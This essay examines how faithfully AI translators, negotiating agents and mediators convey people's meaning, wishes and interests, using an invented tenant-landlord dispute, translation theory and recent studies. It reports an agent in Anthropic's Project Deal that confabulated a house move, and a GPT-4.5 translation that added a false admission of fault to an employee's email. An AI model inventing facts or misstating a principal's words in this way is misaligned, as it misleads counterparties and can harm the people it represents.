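# Fidelity of AI agents that translate for people or represent them

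## Translators, representatives and mediators

An intermediary is an agent through which people communicate or deal with one another. Interpreters, lawyers and diplomats have done this work for centuries, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. These systems translate speech and writing between people who share no language, and they write, bargain and deliberate for people who are absent. Fidelity is how well an agent's words or actions on a person's behalf preserve what that person meant, wanted or needed. These three can differ, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding which of them an agent should preserve.

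Translation is the more established use. Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026) gives the company's own figures: more than a billion people ask Google for translation help each month, and they translate around a trillion words. Over a third of sessions with the live speech feature last longer than five minutes, which suggests that people use it more for conversation than for reading menus. Public services use the technology too. Nació Digital's *Nou aplicatiu amb IA* reported that Barcelona's city council is distributing 201 phone-like devices that translate speech in 82 languages, with 130 going to social services and the rest to the local police and citizens' advice offices. Agents that negotiate are newer, but PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies whose agents already negotiate supplier contracts.

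### Language models and agents

Most of the newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a real text. A procedure compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve similar predictions. Further training on sample answers and ratings of answers makes the program follow instructions. To reply, it produces one fragment, adds it to the text so far and repeats. If the text so far is a Portuguese sentence and a request to translate it into English, the most likely continuation is an English translation.

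This basic procedure has no step that checks the English against the Portuguese. The model usually translates correctly because its training has made correct translations likely, but a sentence with the wrong month can be as fluent as a correct one.

Yao recounts that in 2006 Google Translate relied on statistics about how often words and short phrases occur. Software of that sort could do little besides translate. A large language model can translate a letter, soften it or answer it with only a change of instruction. So the kind of intermediary an agent is depends on what it is allowed to do, not on the technology it uses.

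The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals. Engineers commonly build one by putting a language model in a loop. Software passes incoming messages to the model, whose output may include a command, such as to send an email or accept an offer. The software carries out the command and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats.

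*Project Deal* (2026) describes an office marketplace in which AI agents traded goods for 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each employee first chatted with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Their answers became standing instructions for their own agent. The agents then took turns in a chat channel to post items, make offers and close deals without going back to the employees for approval, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

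### One sentence, three intermediaries

An invented dispute helps show how intermediaries differ. A tenant who speaks only Portuguese rents a flat from a landlord who speaks only English. Her lease runs to the end of May, but he would like the flat back sooner. He has also said he will keep her €1,200 deposit to pay for a stained carpet. She answers, "Posso sair em março se a caução voltar" ("I can leave in March if the deposit comes back").

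A translator renders one party's message in another language, in writing or speech. If a tenant writes to her landlord through a translator, the landlord is the recipient, the person who receives a message through an intermediary. A representative composes messages or makes decisions for one person, the principal. If the tenant uses a representative, she is the principal, and the landlord is both the recipient and the counterparty, the other side in a negotiation. The representative's mandate is what the tenant has authorised it to do, including any limits. A mediator serves all parties at once, for instance by drafting a statement that they can agree on.

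| Intermediary | What the landlord might read | What the intermediary is free to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translator | "I can leave in March if the deposit comes back." | Grammar, word order and idiom. The month, the condition and the strength of the offer stay as they are. |
| Representative | "The lease runs until the end of May. The tenant would consider leaving on 31 March, once the full €1,200 is in her account. Please reply by Friday." | Almost all of the wording, plus the arguments, the timing and what to leave unsaid, within the mandate. |
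| Mediator | "The tenant moves out by 31 March and the landlord returns the deposit on the day she hands over the keys. The two still disagree about the carpet." | The framing of both sides' positions, and which proposals to put forward, so long as neither side gains an unfair advantage from the draft. |

The representative's letter contains a deadline and a reminder about the lease, neither of which the tenant mentioned. Both would be fabrications if a translator added them, but they may be good work by a representative if the tenant let it choose the tactics. The mediator's draft differs even more from what she said. She made the return of the deposit a condition, and the draft makes it one half of a same-day exchange, which she might accept but did not propose.

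In practice one system often does more than one of these jobs. Any representative that writes to this landlord must also translate, and a translation app that quietly softens an angry sentence has started to act as a representative. Human interpreters have always done more than render sentences too. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) draws on studies of the profession to list what else they may do. They ask the speaker to clarify, add short explanations for listeners who lack the background, and refuse to work when they cannot hear properly. The paper, written by researchers at Apple, found the speech translation systems of 2025 far more restricted. Those systems mostly had a choice of language pair and some control over when to start and stop.

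A system that cannot ask the tenant what she meant will sometimes have to guess, but it also has fewer ways to take over her side of the conversation.

The freedom that makes mediators useful could also make them dangerous. In an October 2025 account of discussions at a research retreat, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed language models that help people find consensus among the promising uses of AI. It also warned that such systems could influence decisions inappropriately, for example through biases in their training data. Participants at the retreat pointed out that people change their minds in good deliberation, which complicates any simple idea of a faithful mediator. A mediator that held the tenant and the landlord to their opening positions would preserve what each had said, but it might prevent an agreement that both would come to prefer.

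### Words, meaning, wishes and interests

An agent can be faithful to a person's words, her intended meaning, her stated wishes or her interests. These can differ widely, as they do in the tenant's case.

A translation can get each of the tenant's words right and still lose her meaning. The verb "sair" can mean to leave, to go out or to get out, and "caução" can mean a rental deposit or bail. Every word of "I can get out in March if the bail comes back" is a valid dictionary translation, but the sentence would suggest to the landlord that she is in jail.

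A slip of the tongue produces the opposite case. Suppose she means May ("maio") but says "março" (March), just after explaining that her new flat is free from June. A translator faithful to her words would pass on March. By the standard that Sperber and colleagues describe, what the speaker meant matters more than what she said, and a good interpreter silently corrects an obvious slip where this would not embarrass her, or else signals doubt. But if the translator guesses wrong and she did mean March, the correction moves her offer by two months in a language she cannot read.

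Stated wishes are what a person tells the agent to bring about or avoid, as distinct from the content of any one message. If the tenant asks her representative not to mention the carpet in her correspondence, a letter that states her offer accurately but also argues about the carpet goes against her wishes.

Her interests are whatever would leave her better off, whether or not she has said so or realised it. Suppose that she did mean March, and that her instruction is to get the whole deposit back. The representative gets the landlord to pay the full €1,200, and she leaves at the end of March. But her new flat is not free until June, and a temporary room for April and May costs €400 a month more than her present rent. After that extra €800, the deal is worth €400 to her. If the representative had instead settled for €900 of the deposit and let her stay until the lease ended, which her instruction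 ruled out, she would have kept all €900 and been €500 better off.

The question of which deal the agent should have made is a version of an old dispute over whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what the principal asks, or a trustee, who does what they judge to be in the principal's interest. The arithmetic does not settle it, because the tenant may have reasons for wanting the whole deposit that she has not told the agent. If the agent overrides her and is wrong about her interests, it serves neither her interests nor her wishes.

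Real agents already produce mismatches of this kind. One participant in *Project Deal* found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste accurately, but he had little use for a second one. Another employee's agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, blamed a delay on being busy with a move to a new home. Anthropic describes details in that exchange as confabulated, and suspects that the model was playing the part of a human chatting online. The invention was harmless there, but if an agent made up a new home in the tenant's letter, the landlord could conclude that she had to leave anyway and would have less reason to return the deposit.

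Researchers in different fields measure fidelity to different things, though they often use similar language about serving a person well. For Sperber and colleagues, faithfulness concerns the speaker's intent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, tests whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, regardless of whether they bargain as a human would. It compares the agents with a game-theoretic equilibrium, which is a calculation of how rational bargainers, each with private information, would play. The comparison lets the researchers distinguish agents that create value from those that give it to the counterparty and those that destroy it, through delay or by accepting terms worse than no deal. A good score on one of these tests is weak evidence about the other. For example, a translator that conveys the tenant's sentence perfectly tells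 the landlord that the tenant is willing to leave early, which a shrewd negotiator might have withheld.

An agent also has to learn a person's wishes before it can be faithful to them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, each participant ranked ten books, and researchers compared that ranking with the one the participant's agent produced after a five-minute chat. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, though random guessing would agree on about half. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded.

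### Why it is hard to check

People usually cannot read or hear what an agent says on their behalf. The tenant cannot judge the English letter. The landlord can see that it is fluent and courteous, but he has no access to the Portuguese. Only the intermediary has both. In ordinary conversation, a confused listener looks puzzled and the speaker tries again. Here that works only when an error produces nonsense. The landlord would probably be puzzled by the word "bail", but a wrong month would not puzzle him.

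Some institutions that use these systems have rules that account for this weakness. Police in Calgary have body-worn cameras that translate conversations in more than 50 languages. According to Western Standard's *Calgary police launch real-time translation feature to bridge language barriers*, prosecutors and courts may not use the output as evidence unless a qualified human interpreter has reviewed and certified it. The cameras record the exchange, so an interpreter can review it, but a tenant using a phone app may have neither a recording nor an interpreter.

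Even when everyone shares a language, principals have difficulty checking an agent's work, because they delegate so that they don't have to be present. Those who later see the results may still not recognise a bad one. *Project Deal* ran the same marketplace four times. In two of the runs, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, a larger and stronger model. The same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that both models sold in those two runs, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12.

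The participants then saw the results of all four runs, without knowing which models had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the outcome under Opus and 11 the outcome under Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. These were volunteers from one company trading household items, and Anthropic calls the work a pilot. But they could compare several runs, which most principals will not be able to do. A bike owner who uses one agent once would learn that the bike sold for $38, but not that it could have sold for $65.

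## What a faithful translation preserves

Checking a translation for someone who cannot read it starts with deciding what it should have preserved. Literal content, intent, force, register and effect are all candidates. For most messages, a translation that preserves one of these preserves the others, but the Portuguese tenant could send her landlord two short messages for which that isn't true.

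In one she writes, "O senhor podia devolver-me a caução?", a courteous way of asking for her deposit back. He refuses and complains about the stained carpet again. She replies, "Isto não fica assim." This literally means "This doesn't stay like this", but Portuguese speakers commonly use it to threaten to take a matter further.

Literal content is what the words and grammar state, taking each word in the sense that fits its context. Intent is what the speaker wants the recipient to understand. Force is the kind of act she performs by speaking, such as a request, a threat or a promise. Register is the level of formality, along with the social distance it signals. Effect is whatever the recipient thinks, feels or does on receiving the message. A translator that cared about only one of these might write:

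| Preserved | "O senhor podia devolver-me a caução?" | "Isto não fica assim." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal content | "Could the gentleman give me back the deposit?" | "This doesn't stay like this." |
| Intent | "You owe me the deposit and I would like it back." | "If you keep the money, I will take you to court." |
| Force | "Please return the deposit." | "You haven't heard the last of this." |
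| Register | "Could you return the deposit, sir?" | "This isn't over." |
| Effect | "Sorry to trouble you, but would you mind returning the deposit?" | "You will be hearing from my solicitor." |

Translating the threat literally could do the most harm, because the landlord has just complained about the carpet and might take "This doesn't stay like this" as a promise to clean it.

The version that mentions court is faithful to her intent only if she wanted him to understand that she would sue. If she had a lawsuit in mind but chose to stay vague, the translator has revealed more than she meant to convey. The effect on him is even harder to use as a standard, because she does not control how he reacts. A translator that picks the words most likely to get the money back has begun to bargain for her, which is a representative's job.

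Hardly anyone defends strict word-for-word translation, because it often fails to produce sentences. *Equivalence and Equivalent Effect* (Munday, 2016) gives the example of a verse from the Gospel of John whose Greek words, taken one at a time, come out as "became/happened man, sent from God, name to-him John". Even a minimal English version, "There came a man, sent from God, whose name was John", has to add "there" and "whose". The disagreement is over how much further a translator should go.

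### Equivalence, purpose and loyalty

The best-known description of that choice comes from Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked with Bible translators. *Principles of Correspondence* (Nida, 1964) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Formal equivalence means matching the form and content of the original as closely as possible, sentence for sentence and concept for concept, with footnotes for whatever the reader would otherwise miss. Dynamic equivalence means giving the new readers substantially the same relationship to the message that the original readers had.

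In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells his readers to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a note that this was a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips's English version, which Nida cites as an example of the dynamic approach, has "a hearty handshake all around". For readers who have never seen snow, a dynamic translation might change "white as snow" to "white as egret feathers".

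Nida treated these as two ends of a scale with many acceptable translations in between. The right point depends on the message, the translator's purpose and the audience. He thought opinion was moving towards the dynamic end. That end seems right for the tenant's request, since a landlord gains nothing from learning that he is addressed in Portuguese as "the gentleman".

Her case also shows a difficulty with equivalent effect. A scholar can try to reconstruct how the original readers of Paul's letter reacted, but the tenant's message is meant only for her landlord, who can't read Portuguese. The translator therefore has to imagine how a Portuguese-speaking landlord would have taken it, which is easy for a conventional threat and much harder for a joke or a hint. An equivalent effect may also be unwelcome, since a faithful translation should annoy the landlord if the original would have annoyed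 one who read Portuguese.

In 1978 the German theorist Hans Vermeer offered a more general rule, that the purpose of a translation determines how to translate. His approach is called skopos theory, after the Greek word for purpose. The landlord needs a natural English sentence that he will recognise as a threat. If the dispute reached court, a judge might need the literal wording, with a note on how Portuguese speakers use it. On this view both translations can be right, and it makes little sense to ask which is more faithful without saying what each is for.

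The theory seems to let a client choose any purpose at all, and Anthony Pym complained that it turned translators into "mercenary experts". Christiane Nord, a German translation scholar, accepts in *Function plus Loyalty* (2007) that the rule can sound like "the end justifies the means". In 1989, she had proposed a limit she called loyalty. Under this limit, translators are responsible to the author, the client and the readers, and a purpose is acceptable only if it respects that responsibility. According to *The ethical dimension of translation revision*, authors can demand respect for their intentions, while readers expect a certain relationship between the translation and the original.

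Nord uses "loyalty" for a relationship between people and "fidelity" for similarity between texts, so what she calls loyalty is closer to fidelity to a person. A loyal translator need not do what everyone expects, which may be impossible when expectations conflict, but must foresee and prevent the misunderstandings that could result. In an earlier paper, *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, Nord also says that translators who break with what readers expect of a translation should tell them so and explain why.

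Nord and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, applied these principles in their 1999 German New Testament. Paul warns the Corinthians against *porneia*, a Greek word whose meanings range from prostitution to incest. English Bibles often translate it as "fornication", and German ones as "Unzucht". Dictionaries support both, but Nord points out that "Unzucht" is an obsolete legal term for sexual practices that the law punished. German readers could conclude that the warning concerned other people, the opposite of what Paul wanted. Berger and Nord often used the colloquial word "Sex" instead.

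One reviewer called such modernisation "completely idiotic". Nord replied that the preface had explained the translation's purpose, so critics could judge only whether the translation achieved it. This seems too strong, because readers who know no Greek can learn from a preface that the translators made unusual choices, but still cannot tell whether a particular choice was sound. Those readers are at least better informed than the tenant's landlord, who uses a translation app that normally gives no explanation of the choices behind its English.

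### When to depart from the words

Interpreters, who translate speech as it happens, face the same choices with only seconds to decide. Sperber and colleagues take much of their account from Roderick Jones, a conference interpreter who wrote a 2002 textbook on interpreting. Jones writes that "in order to be faithful to the speaker, the interpreter must betray them". A faithful interpreter betrays only the speaker's words, and says what the speaker would have said if she had been fluent in the listener's language.

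That rule settles many cases, but it doesn't specify what else to imagine about the fluent speaker. If the tenant had lived in England long enough to speak perfect English, she might also have learned what English landlords respond to and written a different letter. To remain a translator, an interpreter should imagine only that she knows the language, not that she has learned those tactics.

A translation can sometimes depart from the literal wording without losing anything the listener needs. An actor who hears "Good luck!" instead of a literal "Break a leg!" gets the whole message. When a reference carries information, such as a politician's name or a sum in a foreign currency, Jones often prefers an explanation to a local substitute. The explanation has to be short enough not to distract from the speaker's point.

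Substitution can also mislead by suggesting that two different things are the same. Translating the Gospel of Mark, Berger and Nord coined the German word "Vorhochzeit" ("pre-wedding") for a period before the wedding when a bridegroom celebrated with his male friends. They wanted an unfamiliar word so that readers would not picture a modern wedding reception.

Translators should be more cautious about altering insults. According to Jones, an interpreter may tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets, but must pass on deliberate speech unchanged, even if it is impolite, dishonest or badly argued. If the tenant calls her landlord a thief and means it, he should hear "thief", since otherwise he will misjudge how far the dispute has gone. But an interpreter in the room can see her wince and start to apologize, while software that works from text cannot see these signs of regret.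 Sperber and colleagues do not apply the rule strictly in their examples, where "a total mess" is one acceptable translation of an obscene description of a disaster.

Small differences in strength matter for the same reason. *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism Vs FBIS/BBCM, OSINT*, a blog post from the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, describes how intelligence agencies translate foreign broadcasts. The significance of a statement may depend on whether an official said "no" or "never", so these agencies value exactness above fluency. The post criticizes newer AI tools for blurring such distinctions and says they may translate the same word as "grain", "gas" or "weapons" on different runs. It gives no measurements of how often this happens. It suggests producing two versions, one in readable prose and one annotated with alternative translations and the system's confidence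 in each.

Ambiguity is harder because it may be accidental or deliberate. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, notes that laws contain deliberate ambiguities, which leave room for judicial interpretation and unforeseen events. A translator who resolves one may change someone's rights. By contrast, Nord and Berger chose a single clear interpretation wherever they could in their translation of the New Testament, because they thought lay readers were in no position to choose between two. Nord held that translators who do this must disclose and justify it, for instance in a footnote.

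The two positions are compatible if the right choice depends on whether the author wanted to leave the detail open. When the tenant says she can leave "in March", she may not have decided on a day, or she may be keeping the last two weeks to bargain with. Either way, a translator should keep the date as vague as she left it.

Sometimes the grammar of the other language makes it impossible to keep an ambiguity. If a Portuguese speaker tells her landlord "Falei com o seu advogado", she can mean that she spoke to the landlord's lawyer or to the lawyer of another man or woman she has mentioned. An English translator has to choose between "your", "his" and "her". If the context does not settle it, the translator has to ask her or flag the doubt.

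Jones describes a sequence of responses for interpreters who are unsure of something, none of which involves presenting a guess as certain. If the detail is minor, they simplify or generalise. If it is important, they ask the speaker, or admit that they missed it if they cannot ask. If poor conditions make this happen repeatedly, they warn the audience and may stop altogether.

### Roles and codes of conduct

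How far an interpreter may go also depends on the setting. Trainers of medical interpreters in the United States commonly distinguish four roles, each more active than the one before. A conduit renders what each person says and adds nothing. A clarifier steps in when someone may not have understood, perhaps by asking the tenant what she meant by "your lawyer". A cultural broker explains a custom causing trouble, such as a form of address the landlord takes for sarcasm. An advocate starts to do a representative's work by acting on one person's behalf, for example by telling the tenant she may be able to contest the deduction for the carpet.

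American professional codes differ over which of these roles they allow. The standards for federal court interpreters require a complete and accurate rendering that keeps the speaker's level of language, with no additions, omissions or explanations. Interpreters must also be impartial and avoid even the appearance of bias. These rules make the interpreter close to a pure conduit, which suits a courtroom because the lawyers can ask a witness to explain and the judge can decide how much weight to give an answer.

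The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's 2004 code of ethics is broader. Under it, interpreters should convey the content and spirit of a message, taking its cultural context into account. They must remain impartial and not give advice, but may be justified in advocating for a patient whose health, well-being or dignity is at risk.

The standard for completeness is even looser at conferences. Jones suggests that when an interpreter and a speaker take turns, the interpretation should last about 75% as long as the original. An interpreter who works while the speaker is talking may even open with an invented "ladies and gentlemen" to let listeners know that the channel works. A court interpreter who did either would breach the federal standards. System designers therefore can't treat human interpreters' practice as a single specification, and an app used at conferences, in clinics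 and in police stations would need a way to identify the setting.

Codes can't settle every case, and some standards regulate the translator as well as the translation. Biel reports that ISO 20771, the international standard for legal translation, requires translators to have formal qualifications and substantial experience in the field, and to continue their training.

### Is there one right translation?

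All of this assumes that the tenant's words mean something definite, which a translation can preserve or lose. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied it. He argued that conflicting translations of a language could fit every relevant fact equally well, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* separates two arguments for this conclusion. One concerns what individual words refer to:

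1. A translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. Her only evidence is his behaviour, above all which sentences he accepts or rejects in situations that she can observe too.
2. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. He says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl.
3. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit. "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" therefore fits all his answers too, along with any he might give in future.
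4. All facts depend on physical facts, and the physical facts that bear on meaning are facts about observable behaviour.
5. Those facts do not favour either translation. So there is no fact about whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their parts.

One objection is that she could point to the animal's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine answered that the question depends on how she translates "is the same as". The speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case he would say yes under either translation. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed stronger versions of the objection, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that Quine could always adjust the rest of the dictionary to compensate.

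The other argument concerns whole sentences. Quine held that two theories of the world could agree about everything observable and still differ about the rest. Two translators who both believe one of these theories could match all of a speaker's claims about observable things with their own, and then one could attribute their shared theory to him while the other attributes its rival. Nothing he could say or do would show which translator is right. From the premise that physical facts fix all other facts, Quine concluded that neither is right, even though one of the speaker's sentences could be true in one translation and false in the other.

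Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every science, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables or trees. Quine replied that choosing a physical theory settles the facts about tables and trees but still leaves translation open. Robert Kirk thought this reply was circular, because it works only if there are no facts about translation beyond which observable sentences match, and that is roughly what the "gavagai" argument was supposed to prove.

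John Searle, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock reject the argument because of where its conclusion leads. They argue that if the conclusion holds for foreigners, it also holds for one's own language, and then the tenant herself could not know what she meant by "March".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* raises a further doubt about the argument from rival theories. A good translation must also preserve the links between sentences, so that someone who accepts one sentence is as likely to accept another as in the original. It is far from clear that two conflicting translations could both do this. Quine later called the claim about whole sentences a "conjecture", though he still thought the claim about reference had a trivial proof.

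Little of this threatens practical translation, and Quine did not think it should. The rival translations of "gavagai" give the whole sentence the same import. Similarly, a landlord who has to return a €1,200 deposit owes the same amount however a philosopher interprets the reference of "caução" (deposit). Translators also choose between rivals on pragmatic grounds, assuming that the speaker is reasonable and thinks in terms of rabbits, as they do.

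A sentence may have several correct translations, so a checker should judge whether a translation is acceptable, not whether it matches a single model answer.

Quine also judged communication by a practical test, which was whether the conversation runs smoothly and people react, in words and actions, as one would predict. This test is sensible for two people who deal with each other over time, but a wrong month in the tenant's offer could pass it until the landlord came for the keys. The tenant could prevent that by pointing to the month on a calendar. Her ability to say what she meant, which Searle and the others defended, is the best evidence a translator has.

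### What machine interpreters can do

The idea of a single model answer still influences machine translation, where researchers commonly score a system by how closely its output resembles a human reference translation. In a 2024 study by Wein and colleagues, speech translation systems outperformed human interpreters on such measures, but people who used the systems for real tasks often found them worse than an interpreter. Sperber and colleagues turned to interpreting studies to explain the gap.

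An August 2025 review describes how interpreters work in terms of immediacy, embodiment and agency, which here means having a wide choice of actions and being able to influence the other people involved. Following Jones, it evaluates the result by its faithfulness, its clarity and the listener's comfort. The review compares these requirements with existing research.

| Requirement | What a good interpreter does | State of machine systems in August 2025 |
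| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediacy | Stays well under five seconds behind the speaker | Broadly meets the standard, though live speech output is less mature than live text |
| Embodiment | Reads gestures, faces and slides | Early work with images and directional sound |
| Agency | Decides when to ask, explain, switch method or stop | Very limited, though conversational speech models offer promising techniques |
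| Intent | Conveys what the speaker meant | Promising methods, but the usual scores do not reward them |
| Uncertainty | Says when something is in doubt | Much research on text, little on speech |
| Speaker's mistakes | Corrects or flags them tactfully | Early work on a sensitive problem |
| Culture | Adapts or explains references | Separate methods, with few studies of users |
| Clarity | Uses short sentences and spells out hidden connections | Early work on short sentences, and little on connections |
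| Comfort | Uses a pleasant voice and spares the listener effort | Largely unexplored |

The paper concludes that, of all these, only immediacy can meet the standards of interpreting. Several other capabilities exist in separate research systems. A language model can explain an idiom when asked, but it is hard for it to recognise during a conversation that a particular listener needs the explanation.

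The paper draws mainly on conference interpreting, where a speaker addresses an audience. A tenant and a landlord in conversation need to take turns more often and have more chances to ask questions, so the paper's list may understate what a translation app would have to do for them.

People may also not want machines to copy interpreters. Sperber and colleagues suggest that users may welcome a human interpreter silently correcting a small slip but not a machine doing the same, or may accept it from a machine only if the screen shows the change. Asking users what they prefer will not fully settle such questions. In Miriam Shlesinger's 1994 study of human interpreting, listeners expressed no particular preference for natural intonation, yet they understood more when they heard it.

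Speech systems have had a year to improve since that review, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. Newer evidence is least encouraging on the requirement to signal doubt. Biel, writing about text translation in August 2026, describes language models as trained to give confident, probable answers rather than admit uncertainty. Jones's interpreter would stop and ask whose lawyer the tenant had spoken to, but a system of this kind is likely to pick "your" or "his" and carry on.

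## Politeness, idiom and disagreement across cultures

People in different cultures use similar words for different purposes. An American employee who ends a request to her boss with "Thank you for your understanding" is being friendly, but a Japanese boss who reads the same line in Japanese may feel that she has taken his consent for granted.

Many requests, refusals and apologies threaten someone's "face", the public self-image that people try to protect, and cultures differ in how they soften the threat. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises research on American and Japanese offices. Americans tend to value direct statements, while Japanese subordinates show deference through hints, apologies and honorifics, which are words and endings that mark respect. Americans may take a Japanese "maybe" for agreement or miss a criticism. Japanese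 colleagues may find Americans blunt or resent their use of first names.

Honorifics are hard to translate both into and out of Japanese. A Japanese name almost always carries one, such as *-san* or a job title like *buchō* ("department head"). "Dear Ken" doesn't indicate Ken's rank, so a translator into Japanese has to decide how respectful the writer is. English has few ways to express the respect that honorifics convey, so most of it is lost in translation from Japanese.

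### A refusal that sounds like a yes

Suppose an American manager asks a Japanese colleague, "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?" An American who could not finish in time might just answer "No". According to Tenzer and colleagues, a Japanese employee may instead signal hesitation with "Kanō desu", literally "It is possible". A translator has at least three options for handling this reply.

| Version | What the manager reads | What he would probably conclude |
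| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | "It is possible." | The report should be ready by five, so he promises it to a client. |
| Adapted | "I'm afraid it won't be ready by then." | The report will be late, so he postpones the client meeting. |
| Literal with an explanation | "It is possible." (Translator's note: this may be a polite way of expressing doubt, or it may simply mean yes. You could ask when she expects to finish.) | He doesn't know yet, so he asks. |

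If she meant to refuse, the literal translation does the most harm because "It is possible" sounds like ordinary English. The manager assumes she means what an English speaker would mean by it, and he does not discover his mistake until five o'clock.

The adapted version works best if the translator has understood her. But "Kanō desu" is also an ordinary way to say in Japanese that something can be done, and it's impossible to tell from the words alone whether she meant yes or no. If she meant yes, the manager has postponed a meeting unnecessarily. Even if she meant no, she chose a phrase that spared them both an open refusal, and the translator has given the manager an open refusal in her name.

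The explained version keeps her words and their ambiguity, and gives him a way to resolve it. But it is slow, which matters in live conversation, and after a dozen such notes he may start to doubt every yes he hears from a Japanese colleague.

Some indirect refusals are less ambiguous than others. In Japanese, "muzukashii desu" ("It is difficult") is a conventional way to decline, so a translator can write "I'm afraid that won't be possible" with more confidence. If an employee says it when asked for a report, a manager who reads a literal translation may offer her extra help with the report.

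### Five emails to a Japanese supervisor

Tenzer and colleagues tested translation in the opposite direction, from English into Japanese. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. The subordinate asked for a two-day extension, declined an event outside working hours, objected to an unrealistic timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data and gave thanks for an approved proposal.

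OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translated each email under three prompts. The plain prompt contained only a request for a translation. The audience prompt included a business translator role for the model, the context that a US subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and a request for a polite tone. The etiquette prompt added a paragraph on Japanese office manners.

The researchers then counted politeness devices in the originals and the 15 translations. The plain prompt kept all ten first names. The audience prompt replaced them with surnames, and the etiquette prompt added job titles. The number of words that intensified an apology or thanks rose from six in the English to 12 under each of the longer prompts. However, the directness of the main message barely changed under any prompt, although Japanese refusals are hard for outsiders to recognise because they are indirect.

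Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated all 15 translations on seven-point scales, without seeing the English. Average ratings for appropriateness were 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the audience prompt and 5.83 for the etiquette prompt. Average ratings for willingness to do what the email asked were 5.41, 5.55 and 5.64, respectively. Both longer prompts reliably increased appropriateness compared with the plain one, but only the etiquette prompt reliably increased willingness to comply.

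These gains are small, and readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from naming the recipient's nationality, because the audience prompt also gave his rank and asked for politeness.

One change is troubling. In the request for an extension, the writer explains that a dashboard she needs is out of date and that its owner has promised to update it within 24 hours. She apologises for the inconvenience but does not blame herself, whereas the etiquette version adds a Japanese phrase meaning "my failure to check properly".

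Tenzer and colleagues classify the admission of fault added in translation as self-deprecation, a normal way to soften a request in Japanese. A Japanese supervisor might dismiss it as a polite formula, or he might take it as the reason for the delay. The raters could not object to the addition because they had never seen the original. If the delay came up in a performance review, the employee would have confessed in writing to a mistake she didn't make, in a language she may not read.

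### Idioms and missing references

An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its separate words. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren and Holland, 2025) is a pilot study of how language models translate idioms and puns. Three popular, free models (unnamed in the paper) translated three marketing emails into about 20 languages. One was a cheese shop's Valentine's email with the subject line "Will you brie mine?" Twenty-two people fluent in those languages provided 87 evaluations of the translations.

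Evaluators found few grammatical errors but many failed jokes. Two of the three models produced Italian text that meant "Do you want to be my cheese?" In German, "the cat's meow", old American slang for something excellent, became "Katzenjammer", a word for misery. Some translations worked, such as a Swedish version that replaced "feline good", a pun on "feeling good", with a phrase that means "purr with joy".

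Translators also have to invent replacements for references that the recipient wouldn't know. One email advertised deodorant for Singles' Day, a shopping festival that began in China. For Korean readers, a model substituted Pepero Day, a local celebration on the same date. The substitution suits an advertisement but would be false in a news report. Even in the advertisement, a translator had to leave the discount code SINGLESDAY unchanged because customers needed to enter it.

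Scores in the pilot ranged from 39% for Igbo and 47% for Mandarin to 86% for Korean, but each score is based on three evaluations. A larger and more reliable follow-up, *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), had seven models translate five marketing emails into 15 languages. Five native speakers of each language, all living in the relevant region, scored the translations from 0 to 3.

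Scores averaged 2.20 for holidays and 2.19 for other cultural references, but 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. The models also left idioms in English more often than anything else. GPT-5 had the highest overall quality score, 2.10, compared with an average of 1.68. Everyday messages would probably be translated better, because advertisements contain far more wordplay than most letters.

### Does cultural fit cost fidelity?

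In theory, a translator often has to choose between keeping an idiom's cultural reference and using a natural equivalent. When a friend walks in just as he is being mentioned, a Chinese speaker may say, "Speak of Cao Cao, and Cao Cao arrives", referring to an ancient warlord. "Speak of the devil" makes the same remark in English but omits the reference to the warlord.

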